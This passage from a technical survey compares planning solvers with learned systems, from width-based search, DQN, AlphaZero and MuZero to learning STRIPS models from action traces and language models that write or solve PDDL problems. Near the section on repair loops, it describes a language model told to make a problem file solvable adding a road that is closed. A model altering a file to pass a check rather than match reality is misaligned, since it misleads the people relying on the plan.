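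Adding 49 more packages doesn't change this, because the same chain still delivers the chosen package, whatever happens to the others. The problem now has more than 10²⁴ states but only 152 facts, which form 11,476 pairs, so IW(2) keeps at most 11,476 states. In many benchmark domains, a planner likewise has to keep track of only one or two other facts at a time to achieve a given fact, however many objects there are.

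Lipovetzky and colleagues report results on 37,921 problems, made by splitting each problem from 37 benchmark domains into one problem per goal fact. IW(1) solved 37% of them and IW(2) another 51%. Including runs with higher values of *k*, IW solved 34,627, almost as many as a search guided by the additive heuristic (34,849) and far more than plain breadth-first search (9,010). IW did not use the goal to guide its search, and it did not use the actions' preconditions and effects.

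Splitting the goal matters because most benchmark problems have goals made up of several facts, and the width can then be much larger. Practical planners therefore achieve the goals one at a time or combine novelty with other estimates. These methods need only the states, so they also work where the dynamics are a program rather than a PDDL file. Francès, Ramírez and colleagues (2017), in *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated*, present this as the methods' advantage over ordinary classical planners.

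In Atari games, IW(1) explores without considering the score, picks the highest-scoring path it has found, takes the first action on that path and starts again. Lipovetzky and colleagues compared it on 54 games with UCT, a standard method that samples many action sequences and concentrates on those that have scored well. With a limit of 150,000 simulated frames per decision, IW(1) scored higher in 31 games and UCT in 19.

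In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and gets a point for each crossing. The chicken has to move up for at least 240 frames to score, which random sampling almost never achieves. UCT scored 0 and IW(1) scored 31. But in the median game, IW(1) took about 22 seconds of computing to choose each action, which lasts a twelfth of a second.

### How DQN learns to play

DQN (deep Q-network), from the company DeepMind, plays without looking ahead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it on seven games. The neural network takes the last four screens as input and outputs a number Q(s, a) for each action *a*, which estimates the total future reward if the player does *a* now and plays as well as possible afterwards. ACAS X also uses such numbers, but its solver computes them from written transition probabilities,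 while DQN is model-free and estimates them from play.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program chooses the action with the highest Q, or sometimes a random action so that it tries new things.
2. It stores the screens, the action, the reward *r* and the screens that followed.
3. It draws a random batch of stored experiences and adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves closer to r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the situation that followed and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

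Suppose the network estimates 0.5 for moving the paddle up in Pong. The move brings no immediate reward, but the best action in the next situation has an estimate of 0.8. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so training raises the estimate of 0.5. Over many such updates, the value of winning a point spreads back to the moves that led to it.

The target depends on the network's own estimates, so errors can compound. Drawing old experiences at random helps because consecutive screens are nearly identical. The later version computes the targets with a copy of the network that changes only occasionally.

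Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested that version on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). It outperformed the best earlier learning methods in 43 games. In 29, it achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's score, with random play counting as zero. They used the same program and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each, on about 38 days' worth of play. The human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

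### Half a second per move

The 2015 planner scored higher than the first DQN in all seven games that both had played, but it read the console's memory, while DQN used only the screen. *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (Bandres, Bonet and Geffner, 2018) made a closer comparison by giving the planner features of the screen instead of the memory. The paper divides the screen into 224 tiles. A feature might record that a tile contains a certain colour, or that two colours appear a certain distance apart, either within the current screen or between the previous screen and the current one. There are about 20.6 million features in all. Other researchers had designed them by hand, using DQN's network as a guide.

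Breadth-first search also works poorly with short deadlines, because it must finish each depth before it goes deeper. Rollout IW(1) instead follows one action sequence at a time and continues as long as the sequence keeps reaching some feature in fewer steps than any earlier one, so it can look far ahead even if time runs out early. The planner made one decision every 15 frames, so real-time play would allow a quarter of a second per decision. Bandres and colleagues gave it half a second, and 32 seconds in a further test.

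| Game | Planner, 0.5 s | Planner, 32 s | DQN | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 48,700 | 87,600 | 6,012 | 8,503 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13,747 | 21,833 | 2,311 | 15,693 |
| Breakout | 80 | 370 | 401 | 32 |
| Pong | −1.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| Freeway | 3.6 | 10 | 30.3 | 29.6 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 100 | 1,080 | 0 | 4,367 |
| Games at or above the human score, out of 49 | 25 | 37 | 23 | – |

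Geffner concluded that the two methods "perform comparably well", which is reasonable for this version of the planner. But this version also treats losing a life as a very large penalty and searches separately at different score levels. Without these additions, the half-second planner matched the human in 19 games, fewer than DQN. Bandres and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is less fair to learners than to humans, although DQN's training also made some use of the life counter.

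The emulator gives the planner a bigger advantage because it lets the planner try thousands of futures and see exactly what would happen, which neither DQN nor the human tester could do. The planner chooses actions using only the screen, but the emulator still keeps the hidden memory needed to simulate those futures correctly. The method also relies on each action having only one possible outcome, and Bandres and colleagues leave games with random effects to future work.

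Learners have since improved a great deal. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set, after far more training than DQN. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding how the two methods work than for deciding which one plays Atari better.

### Fast learners, slow solvers

Geffner concludes from these results that, in general, learners train slowly but then act fast because they only have to run their networks, while solvers need no training, even in a new domain, but have to deliberate before they act.

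Geffner compares learners and solvers with the two systems that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic and specialised, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and general. Solving a Sudoku takes System 2, but System 2 relies on System 1 to guide where to look. Geffner wants AI to integrate learners and solvers in a similar way, because reasoning takes too much computation without something fast to guide it.

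The analogy fits DQN and IW(1) better than it fits other programs. ACAS X's solver finishes its work before take-off, so in flight the system looks up its actions in a table. A planner's heuristic, which Geffner compares to a gut feeling, also fits poorly. It is fast, but a program computes it from the model without any experience, so a process can be fast without being learned. Not every solver is transparent, either. The Atari planner can show the moves it expects to make, but its model is an emulator, which does not explain why things happen.

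Some psychologists also doubt that the mind divides so neatly. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that features such as speed, lack of effort and lack of awareness often don't occur together. But Geffner's case for combining learners and solvers doesn't depend on the psychology, and the programs that combine them are better evidence for it.

### The fixed-size argument

In 2018 Geffner also gave a technical reason why learners could not replace solvers. He wrote that a neural network has a fixed input size, so it cannot emulate a planner even within one domain unless every instance fits that size. Chess and Go meet this condition because their board size is fixed, but the blocks world can have any number of blocks. Bonet made the same point about Gripper in 2019, saying that no deep network could solve it for an arbitrary number of balls.

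This claim was too strong. In 2018 Sam Toyer and colleagues had already presented Action Schema Networks, which have one unit for each fact and each possible action in a problem. Units of the same kind share learned weights, so weights trained on small problems can be reused in a larger network for a larger problem. In 2022 Simon Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner themselves trained graph neural networks, which pass messages between the objects in a problem and accept any number of objects. These networks learned policies that solved larger instances than those in training, in domains including Gripper. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also accept inputs of varying length.

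A weaker version of the argument still holds. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner found that their networks fail in domains where the right action depends on relationships that their message passing can't detect. A network trained on Gripper is also no use for stacking blocks, whereas FF needs only a new file describing the task. And if a network has a fixed number of layers, the computation it does per answer grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so such a network can't solve every instance unless P = PSPACE, which most theorists doubt. A program can get around this limit by running the network many times, as language models do when they write out long chains of reasoning and AlphaZero does when it searches.

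### AlphaZero: a learner inside a search

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its programmers supplied the rules of each game, which serve as an exact model, and it learned everything else by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position *s* and outputs a probability P(s, a) for each move *a* and an estimate of who will win.

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position to a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. At each step along the way, it picks the move with the highest value of

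Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the move's average result so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* is a setting. The second term favours moves that the network scores highly and the search has rarely tried. As visits increase, the results matter more and the network's initial estimate matters less.

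The search also trains the network. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search finds a strong reply to the first and makes 80 of its 100 visits to the second. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 0.2 and 0.8, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. A better network improves the next search, which then provides better training targets. Geffner describes this as learning by imitation with a planner as the teacher.

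In the results that Bonet reproduces, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two hours. Training was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

### Learning the model as well

AlphaZero needs a game's rules to search, but its successor, MuZero, learns a model to use in their place. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes this model, which is made of three neural networks. The first turns the recent screens or the board into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third predicts good moves and the eventual result from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's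 network does from a real position. MuZero then runs much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but through hidden states.

Training compares the predicted rewards and results with what happened in play, and the predicted moves with what the search recommended. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, so the model can leave out details that don't affect the score, such as a flickering background. MuZero set a new record on Atari and matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the three board games, although it was still given the legal moves in the current position.

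Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a model that predicts what it will observe and what reward it will receive. It then trains a policy on sequences generated by the model instead of the real environment. When it acts, it runs the policy without any search. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) reports that Dreamer worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Without human examples, it also learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps such as making the right tools.

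Later in 2025, Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds from recordings of human play alone, without practising in the game, though it succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it searched for arm movements that its model predicted would produce that result, and it moved objects in laboratories where it had not trained. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates explorable scenes from a text description in real time, but they stay consistent for only a few minutes.

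### Models that nobody can read

These systems weaken the old objection that someone has to write the model, but their models lack some of the advantages of a written one. A user can redirect the Gripper robot by changing one line. MuZero's hidden state has no variables that a user would recognise and could edit, so the user has to change the reward and train again.

MuZero's model may be unreliable even for playing the same game in a different way. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that the model predicts a policy's performance poorly when the policy differs from those MuZero followed during training. This makes sense, since MuZero is trained to be accurate only about the play it considers. A PDDL description of an action, by contrast, is equally accurate in every plan that uses it.

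Errors are also harder to trace. To tell whether the model or the search was at fault, an engineer would first have to find out what MuZero's hidden states represent. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) attempts this by training MuZero to reconstruct the screen or board from them. The reconstructions get worse the further ahead the model predicts, and they are better for board games than for Atari. Dreamer's predictions are easier to inspect because a person can view them as images, but the images don't show why the model made those predictions. Other researchers learn models in planning languages so that people can read the models.

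### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers keep writing what they know into their programs, which helps at first, but that progress then stalls and general methods that can use more computing power overtake these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

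Sutton's argument counts against expert rules, hand-written HTN methods and, to some extent, the hand-written models that planners need. It doesn't count against solvers such as FF or IW, because he names search as well as learning among the methods that keep improving with more computing power. MuZero supports his argument, because it played at least as well as AlphaZero without being given the rules. DQN also supports it, because it learned its own features of the screen, while the Atari planner needed features that people had designed.

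Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people were still building in knowledge, but in a different place. The networks that succeeded at vision, for example, can recognise an object wherever it appears in the image because engineers gave them a structure that lets them do so. Brooks also objected to how much data and computing power the networks needed.

Sutton's examples also come mostly from tasks where practice or data is plentiful. A program can restart a chess game millions of times, but NASA had only one Deep Space 1, and an aircraft collision avoidance system can't safely learn by trial and error in real flights. Engineers could train a program in a simulator instead, but someone has to write the simulator, and its errors will affect what the program learns.

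## Where planning models come from: action traces and plain-language descriptions

The oldest objection to solvers is that they just move the labour and errors of programming into modelling. The Pathfinder, ACAS X and Remote Agent teams all put a lot of work into building, tuning or testing their models, which gives this objection some support.

A modelling error can also be hard to notice. Suppose someone writes the delivery problem and forgets the line that deletes the truck's old position when it drives. As in the delete relaxation, a truck that has driven from A to B is then still at A in the model, so the planner leaves out the trip back and the real truck ends up at B. No program reports an error, and a plan checker that uses the same model will accept the plan.

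The effort of writing a model depends on which part someone has to write, and how often. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) discusses planners that test video games. An expert writes the domain file, which describes the actions, and revises it only after a major change to the game. A program can extract the initial state from the game. But somebody has to write a new goal for every test, and one domain file may serve hundreds of tests. The objection is therefore weaker when many problems share one stable set of actions, and stronger when the actions keep changing or the people who know the goals can't write PDDL.

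MuZero learns its model, so no one has to write it by hand, but people can't read the result. Researchers have tried to get readable models without hand-writing them, either by inferring them from records of actions or by having a language model translate plain-language descriptions into PDDL.

### Finding hidden facts in a list of actions

An action trace lists an agent's actions in the order it carried them out. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) presents SIFT, an algorithm that recovers a STRIPS model from such traces. Because the traces contain no states, SIFT has to infer both which facts exist and how each action changes them.

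Suppose a one-handed robot carries balls between rooms, and a trace contains four actions:

1. pick up ball 1 in room B;
2. move from B to A;
3. drop ball 1 in A;
4. pick up ball 1 in A.

Without using the meanings of "pick up" and "drop", SIFT tests hypotheses of the form "there is a fact about each ball that these actions change and no others do". The test relies on the assumption that an action in the hidden model never makes a fact true when it is already true, or false when it is already false. So if two actions affect the same fact and no action between them does, one must make it true and the other false.

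| Actions that might change a fact about the ball | Those actions in the trace, for ball 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Pick up, pick up | Rejected, because "pick up" would need two opposite effects |
| Pick up and drop | Pick up, drop, pick up | Possible, if the two actions have opposite effects |
| Drop | Drop | Possible so far |

The second hypothesis describes the robot holding the ball. SIFT doesn't name this fact or distinguish "holding" from "not holding", but either version leads to the same behaviour. SIFT keeps the third hypothesis only because the trace is short. If the robot later drops ball 1 again, one drop will follow another and SIFT will reject the hypothesis.

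SIFT then uses the surviving facts to work out the preconditions. It reconstructs whether each fact was true at each point in the trace, and finds the facts that always had the same value before a particular action. The robot was holding the ball before every drop and not holding it before every pick-up, so these become the preconditions for dropping and picking up.

The same test works for facts about two or more objects, such as which room a ball is in. The actions in Gripper allow 16,383 hypotheses for facts about two objects. SIFT reduces this to 12 by sorting objects into types according to where they appear in the actions, which rules out facts that treat a ball as a room. Each test takes time proportional to the length of the traces.

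### How many traces are enough

Gösgens and colleagues prove that a fact from the hidden model always passes the test. They also prove that some finite set of traces eliminates every false hypothesis, which makes the learned model equivalent to the hidden one. This second result requires traces that also indicate when two action sequences start from or lead to the same state. The proofs don't provide a way to determine when to stop collecting traces, and Gösgens and colleagues say this question may be undecidable in general.

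The SIFT experiments covered 14 versions of standard planning domains. The traces came from the known models, and the learned models were then checked on larger problems, using both permitted and forbidden action sequences. With five traces per domain and no information about shared states, the learned models passed every test in 12 of the 14. The traces in these domains had between 25 and 800 actions each.

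The researchers had chosen trace lengths for which five traces would be enough, so these perfect scores measure how much data SIFT needs rather than how often it succeeds with whatever data a user has. In a delivery domain, the success rate was 36% with one trace, 84% with three and 100% with four.

SIFT failed almost completely on the other two domains, Grid and Sokoban, even with 10,000 actions per trace. In Sokoban, random actions soon push a box somewhere it can't be brought back from, and the rest of the trace then adds little new information. An average of 126 hypotheses survived in Sokoban instead of three. SIFT learned both domains correctly when the traces also showed shared states, or when the researchers added an action, such as pulling a box, that reversed an otherwise permanent change. The problem could be worse outside a simulator, because people won't want a robot to try every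 irreversible action to learn its effects.

Even when it runs correctly, SIFT doesn't learn a compact description of relations that no action changes, such as which rooms connect, and the user has to supply these relations for each new problem. It also misses effects that never change which actions are possible. If dropping a ball scratches it but the robot can still pick it up, the traces contain no sign of the scratch, and a user who cares about scratches would have to add that effect by hand.

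Traces with too little variety produce rules that don't exist. In the four-action example, the robot moves only once, while carrying a ball, so SIFT would treat carrying something as a precondition of moving until a trace shows the robot moving empty-handed. Inaccurate traces can make SIFT reject facts that are true. If the record omits the drop, one pick-up follows another and SIFT rejects the "holding" fact. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a hypothesis only after several traces contradict it, but leave this for future work.

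A person can catch some of these errors by reading the model. For Gripper, SIFT found six facts, which the researchers could label with phrases such as "ball is grabbed" and "location of the robot". An unnecessary precondition for moving would stand out in a model that small. The model for the sliding-tile puzzle is harder to read. The hidden model has only two facts that change, but SIFT found 26 because it also keeps redundant facts that are consistent with the traces. These are correct, but a reader has to work out what each one means.

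### Traces that leave out objects

SIFT requires traces that list every object involved in each action. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the trace must include the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters, whereas a person watching would just write "up". This requirement assumes that whoever recorded the trace already knew much of the model.

Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025) removed this requirement in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* with an algorithm called SYNTH. It learns models in STRIPS+, a version of STRIPS in which an action's preconditions can identify objects that aren't among the action's arguments. The preconditions of "up", for example, identify the empty cell, then the cell below it, then the tile in that cell. SYNTH builds each object's description by adding conditions until they fit exactly one object in each state where the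 agent did the action. Unlike SIFT, SYNTH needs the states as input, although they may omit some facts that follow from others, such as which cell is empty.

Jansen and colleagues prove that SYNTH recovers an equivalent model if the preconditions identify the missing objects one at a time and the traces are rich enough. In their experiments, SYNTH learned each domain from one random trace of up to 10,000 steps, with about half the usual objects missing from the actions. The learned models passed every test. Again, the researchers had chosen training problems large enough to give this result. Small ones can mislead SYNTH, because a description may pick out a single object only by coincidence. In a version of Gripper with two rooms, SYNTH finds the description "the other room", which stops working as soon as there is a third. (The learned actions didn't use it.)

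In May 2026, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, combined the two methods in SYNTH+, which can learn from partial information about both actions and states. They illustrate it with an agent that delivers packages on a grid, and SYNTH+ can learn the model from any of these combinations:

| What the trace shows about actions | What it shows about states |
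|---|---|
| Move to a named cell; pick up a named package; drop | Nothing |
| Right, left, up or down; pick up a named package; drop | The agent's position, and which cells are next to each other |
| Right, left, up or down; pick up; drop | The same, plus any package in the agent's own cell, with at most one package per cell |

The last row is close to what a real agent might perceive, since the agent doesn't have to see packages elsewhere on the grid. In each case, SYNTH+ discovers for itself that the agent is carrying a package.

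SYNTH+ infers the objects that a trace leaves out by looking for facts that can be true of only one object at a time. Suppose a trace from the blocks world contains "pick up A" and then "stack on B", without naming the block that the robot stacks. SYNTH+ tests the hypothesis that picking up a block makes some fact true of it, and that stacking makes the fact false of whichever block it is currently true of. The hypothesis is consistent if the fact is never true of two blocks at once. This fact is equivalent to "holding", so SYNTH+ can infer that the block on B must be A. It can then learn which blocks are on which others. If the trace later contains "unstack A", SYNTH+ can infer that B was underneath.

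Gösgens and colleagues prove that this works if two conditions hold and the traces are suitable. There must be an order in which the algorithm can learn each hidden fact and missing object from earlier ones, and the agent must always be able to return to its starting state. These conditions are not necessary, and SYNTH+ also learned some domains where the agent can't always return to its starting state.

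The experiments covered 14 domains with no state information and three with some. In the first group, the traces contained on average 55% of the objects SIFT would need. The learned models correctly classified all permitted and forbidden sequences in the tests. Learning took less than three minutes in 13 of the 14 domains, but 31 hours in Driverlog, a transport problem with drivers and trucks, where the algorithm generated 1.5 million hypotheses.

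The researchers removed only objects that the algorithm could recover, so the experiments confirm the theory but don't show how often ordinary records meet its conditions. All the traces for SIFT, SYNTH and SYNTH+ came from existing planning models. A system using a warehouse camera would first have to turn video into a list of separate actions and recognise the same box each time it appears, and it would make mistakes.

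### STRIPS models from transformers

Neural networks can also learn from action traces, but what they learn is usually unreadable. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible after the ones before it. They then extracted STRIPS models from the trained networks and gave them to an ordinary planner.

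One of their networks uses stick-breaking attention, which suits this task because whether a fact is true depends only on the last action that changed it. When a transformer processes the action at position *i*, it scores each earlier action *j* for relevance. If S(i, j) is that score, between 0 and 1, stick-breaking attention gives action *j* the weight

S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − S(i, i−1)).

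Suppose the robot picks up a ball, moves, drops the ball and tries to drop it again. If the first three actions score 1, 0 and 1 for "affects whether the robot is holding the ball", the pick-up gets a weight of 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 1) = 0, and the first drop gets a weight of 1. The network can then predict from the first drop that the second is impossible.

To extract the model, Núñez-Molina and colleagues added artificial actions to the traces. Some set the facts of the initial state. Others changed no facts and were possible only if a particular fact was true, such as "block A is on block B". After training, the network could predict whether one of these test actions was possible at any point in a trace, and the researchers used the prediction as the truth value of the corresponding fact. They made a fact a precondition of an action if it held at least 95% of the time before that action,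 and took the most frequent change as the action's effect.

Most training traces had at most 50 actions and the test traces up to 200, but for the maze these limits were 200 and 400. A trace counted as correct only if the network was right about every action in it. The last column shows how often the planner succeeded with a STRIPS model extracted from the shorter training traces. These success rates were the same for all three networks.

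| Domain | Longer traces correct: standard transformer | With rotary position encoding | With stick-breaking attention | Planning success with the extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, 8 blocks | 24% | 36% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Ferry, 8 cars | 26% | 53% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Sliding puzzle, 8 tiles | 25% | 40% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Maze, 7 × 7 | 51% | 58% | 95.8% | 98% |
| Logistics, 5 cities | 28% | 41% | 98.7% | 100% |

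The standard transformers failed on most of the longer traces, yet the STRIPS models extracted from them were accurate enough for nearly perfect planning. The transformers had learned the effect of each action well enough to predict short sequences, but their predictions became unreliable over long ones. A STRIPS model doesn't have this problem, because a planner applies the same rule to the current state at step 200 as at step 2. But the STRIPS models have to be extracted using short traces. When the researchers used the standard transformers' predictions on the longer traces instead, planning success fell to zero in the blocks world and to at most 32% elsewhere.

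Núñez-Molina and colleagues also built a network whose parameters correspond directly to preconditions and effects. It was harder to train, and with eight blocks it classified only 29% of the longer traces correctly. This fits Sutton's warning about building in structure, although stick-breaking attention is also structure that people chose to suit the problem.

The networks needed much more information than SIFT. The researchers trained them on 100,000 traces per problem, with labels showing which actions were impossible. The stick-breaking network's test actions also supplied every fact and its value at the end of each trace, so the network didn't have to learn which facts to use. Each network covered a fixed set of objects, with fewer than 100 facts. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer trained only to predict possible actions can contain a correct planning model, but it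 doesn't show that a language model trained on ordinary text contains one.

### From a description to a problem file

Traces reveal what actions do, but not what anybody wants. For this, a user can describe the task in plain language and have a language model write the problem file, which lists the objects, initial facts and goal. A planner then does the search. Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, describe a typical pipeline, in which somebody has already written the domain file:

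1. The language model reads the description and the domain file and writes a problem file.
2. One program checks the syntax, and another checks that the file uses only declared objects and the kinds of facts defined in the domain file.
3. A planner looks for a plan, and a separate program checks it.
4. A language model acts as a critic. It compares the problem file with the description and lists any differences.
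5. If a check fails, the first language model receives its old file and the error reports and makes the smallest changes that would fix the errors.

The loop ends when the file passes every check, when the language model stops changing it, when there is no specific feedback to give, or after three attempts.

These checks catch different errors. Suppose the user asks for the package to go to B and the truck to return to A. The language model might write any of these files:

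| Problem file | Parses | Has a plan | Matches the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bracket is missing | No | – | – |
| "Truck at A" is missing from the initial facts | Yes | No | No |
| "Truck at A" is missing from the goal | Yes | Yes, with 3 actions | No |
| Nothing is missing | Yes | Yes, with 4 actions | Yes |

The third file is the dangerous one because it omits part of the request but is still valid PDDL. The planner solves it at once, and the plan achieves the goal stated in the file but leaves the truck in the wrong place. Only the critic or a person could detect the omission.

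The repair loop can introduce errors of this kind. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery file that omits the connection between two locations. The planner finds no plan, and the language model repairs the file by adding the missing connection. This repair is right if the description mentions a road between them. But if the only road is closed, the correct file has no plan, and a language model told to make the file solvable may add the connection anyway.

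### How often the files are right

Jiang and colleagues tested problem files on a large scale. They generated problems in 13 domains with up to 40 objects and used templates to turn each one into a plain-language description. They trained several small language models on such pairs and tested them on 1,000 new ones, with up to five rounds of repair. The results for one of them, Llama 3.1-8B, were:

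| Version | Files that parse | Parsed files that have a plan | Average overlap with the facts in the correct file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 9.7% | 52.9% |
| After training | 85.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| After training, with repair | 84.9% | 80.7% | 82.8% |

Three-quarters of the original model's files parsed, but hardly any of those had a plan, so syntax was not its main difficulty. Training accounted for almost all of the improvement. After training, about 69% of all files parsed and had a plan, both with and without repair (the product of the first two columns).

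The first two columns don't measure whether a file matches the description. The overlap comes closer, but a goal may be only one or two facts out of twenty, so a file with the wrong goal can still score over 90%. Jiang and colleagues also compared the resulting plans with those for the correct files and report 81.2% agreement with repair. By their own definitions, agreement can't be higher than the 69% of files that had a plan, so the 81.2% is hard to interpret.

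Rosa and colleagues tested whether the files their pipeline accepted were correct. They ran it with GPT-4.1 mini on 60 problems in each of three groups, then compared the results with reference files withheld from the pipeline. The pipeline's checks could accept many more files than matched the references. This gap remained in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with durations and numerical quantities, even when more files passed the checks. Runs with the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

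A correct file can differ from the reference. In three of the classical domains, Rosa and colleagues could use a program that tests whether two files mean the same thing, even if one goal leaves out facts that follow from the rest. Elsewhere they could only check whether the objects, facts and goals matched after renaming, which can reject a correct file written differently. The critic, by contrast, can accept a wrong file. In the main experiments, the critic was the same language model that wrote the files, so it could misread an ambiguous description the same way twice.

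### Goals and whole domains

Translating only the goal is easier, and the results are better. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from employees of their company, more than half written by people who had never written a planning model. The goals covered eight domains, half from planning competitions and half inspired by video games. The domain file had no way to express 45 of the goals, and for those the right response was to explain why. The team tested six language models from 2025, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, once on each goal.

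The models answered between 92% and 96% correctly. The best and worst differed by about three goals out of 90, too few to rank them. Their most common mistake was writing a goal for a request that the domain file couldn't express, which happened with two to four of the 45 such requests. Only one response in the whole experiment had invalid syntax.

For example, a tester might ask for a truck to reach B undamaged, in a domain that has no fact about damage. If a language model writes only "truck at B", the goal is valid and the planner can achieve it, but the tester may believe that the plan protects the truck. Balyo and colleagues found many such mistakes with an early version of their instructions, and reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. The remaining mistakes are fairly easy for a person to catch, because a goal is usually only a few lines long and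 whoever asked for it knows what it should contain. However, a tester who can't read PDDL would need someone to translate the goal back into plain language.

The evidence for whole domain files is less encouraging. Balyo and colleagues, citing work from 2025, say that language models can help write them but that experts still need to be involved. Rosa and colleagues mention earlier systems that improve generated domain files with corrections from people, error messages from PDDL validators, or feedback from trying actions in the environment. A domain file also matters more than a problem file, because one wrong action description can affect every plan computed with it.

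Action traces can help check a generated domain file. If the file rules out a sequence of actions that happened, it must be wrong. But this test finds only models that are too strict. The drive action from the start of this section, which is missing a deletion, permits everything a real truck can do and more, so no real trace will contradict it.

To find such an error, someone has to test whether the model rules out what it should. The tests of SIFT and SYNTH+ did this with forbidden action sequences. A user can also give the planner an impossible goal, such as having the truck at A and B at the same time. With a correct domain file, the planner finds no plan. If the deletion is missing, it returns a plan with one action, "drive to B", which also points to the faulty line.

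## Large language models on planning competition tasks

A language model that can write a PDDL file can also read one, so a user could skip the planner and ask the language model for the plan. In 2023 this rarely worked. In a 2026 test on competition-style tasks, the best language model solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planner, but none of its plans was guaranteed to be correct.

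### The case against language models as planners

The best-known sceptics are Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University, who in 2023 published PlanBench, a test that gives a language model planning problems and checks its plans with a program. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) summarises the group's findings. The plans often looked plausible but failed the check, especially when the group replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in the blocks world only if the prompt was written for that narrow kind of problem. Plans got worse when a language model criticised its own work, but improved with feedback from a reliable external checker.

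VAL, the usual plan checker for PDDL, applies a plan's actions in order. It tests each action's preconditions and, at the end, the goal. In the delivery problem, a plan that begins "drive to B, load the package" fails at its second action because the package is still at A. In the plan "load, drive to B, unload", every action's preconditions hold, but the plan fails because the goal requires the truck to be back at A.

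In 2024 Kambhampati's group proposed LLM-Modulo, a design in which a language model generates a plan, checkers identify what is wrong with it, and the language model tries again until a plan passes every check. If the checkers are reliable, every plan that passes is valid, but the loop can run forever without producing one. The checkers also need a model of the domain, which somebody still has to write.

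The group later tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier language models but remained unreliable on larger problems and on problems with disguised names. The preview version correctly labelled only 27% of the unsolvable blocks-world problems.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that the language models were unlikely to have seen the tasks in training. The tasks had up to 477 blocks in the blocks world and up to 470 passengers in Miconic, a lift domain.

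Each language model got one attempt per task and could not use tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to solve the task. The prompt contained the domain and problem files, a list of common mistakes, and a solved example from each of two other domains. VAL checked every plan. LAMA, the 2008 competition winner, had 30 minutes and one processor core per task, and stopped at its first plan.

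The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. A version from 2026 added other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| System | Tasks solved, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | – |

The rise from 0 to 245 is far too large to be due to chance, and Gemini's result is strong evidence that language models can produce long, correct plans without outside help. However, Gemini beat the best planner by only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, so its lead is weak evidence that it is the better planner, even on these domains.

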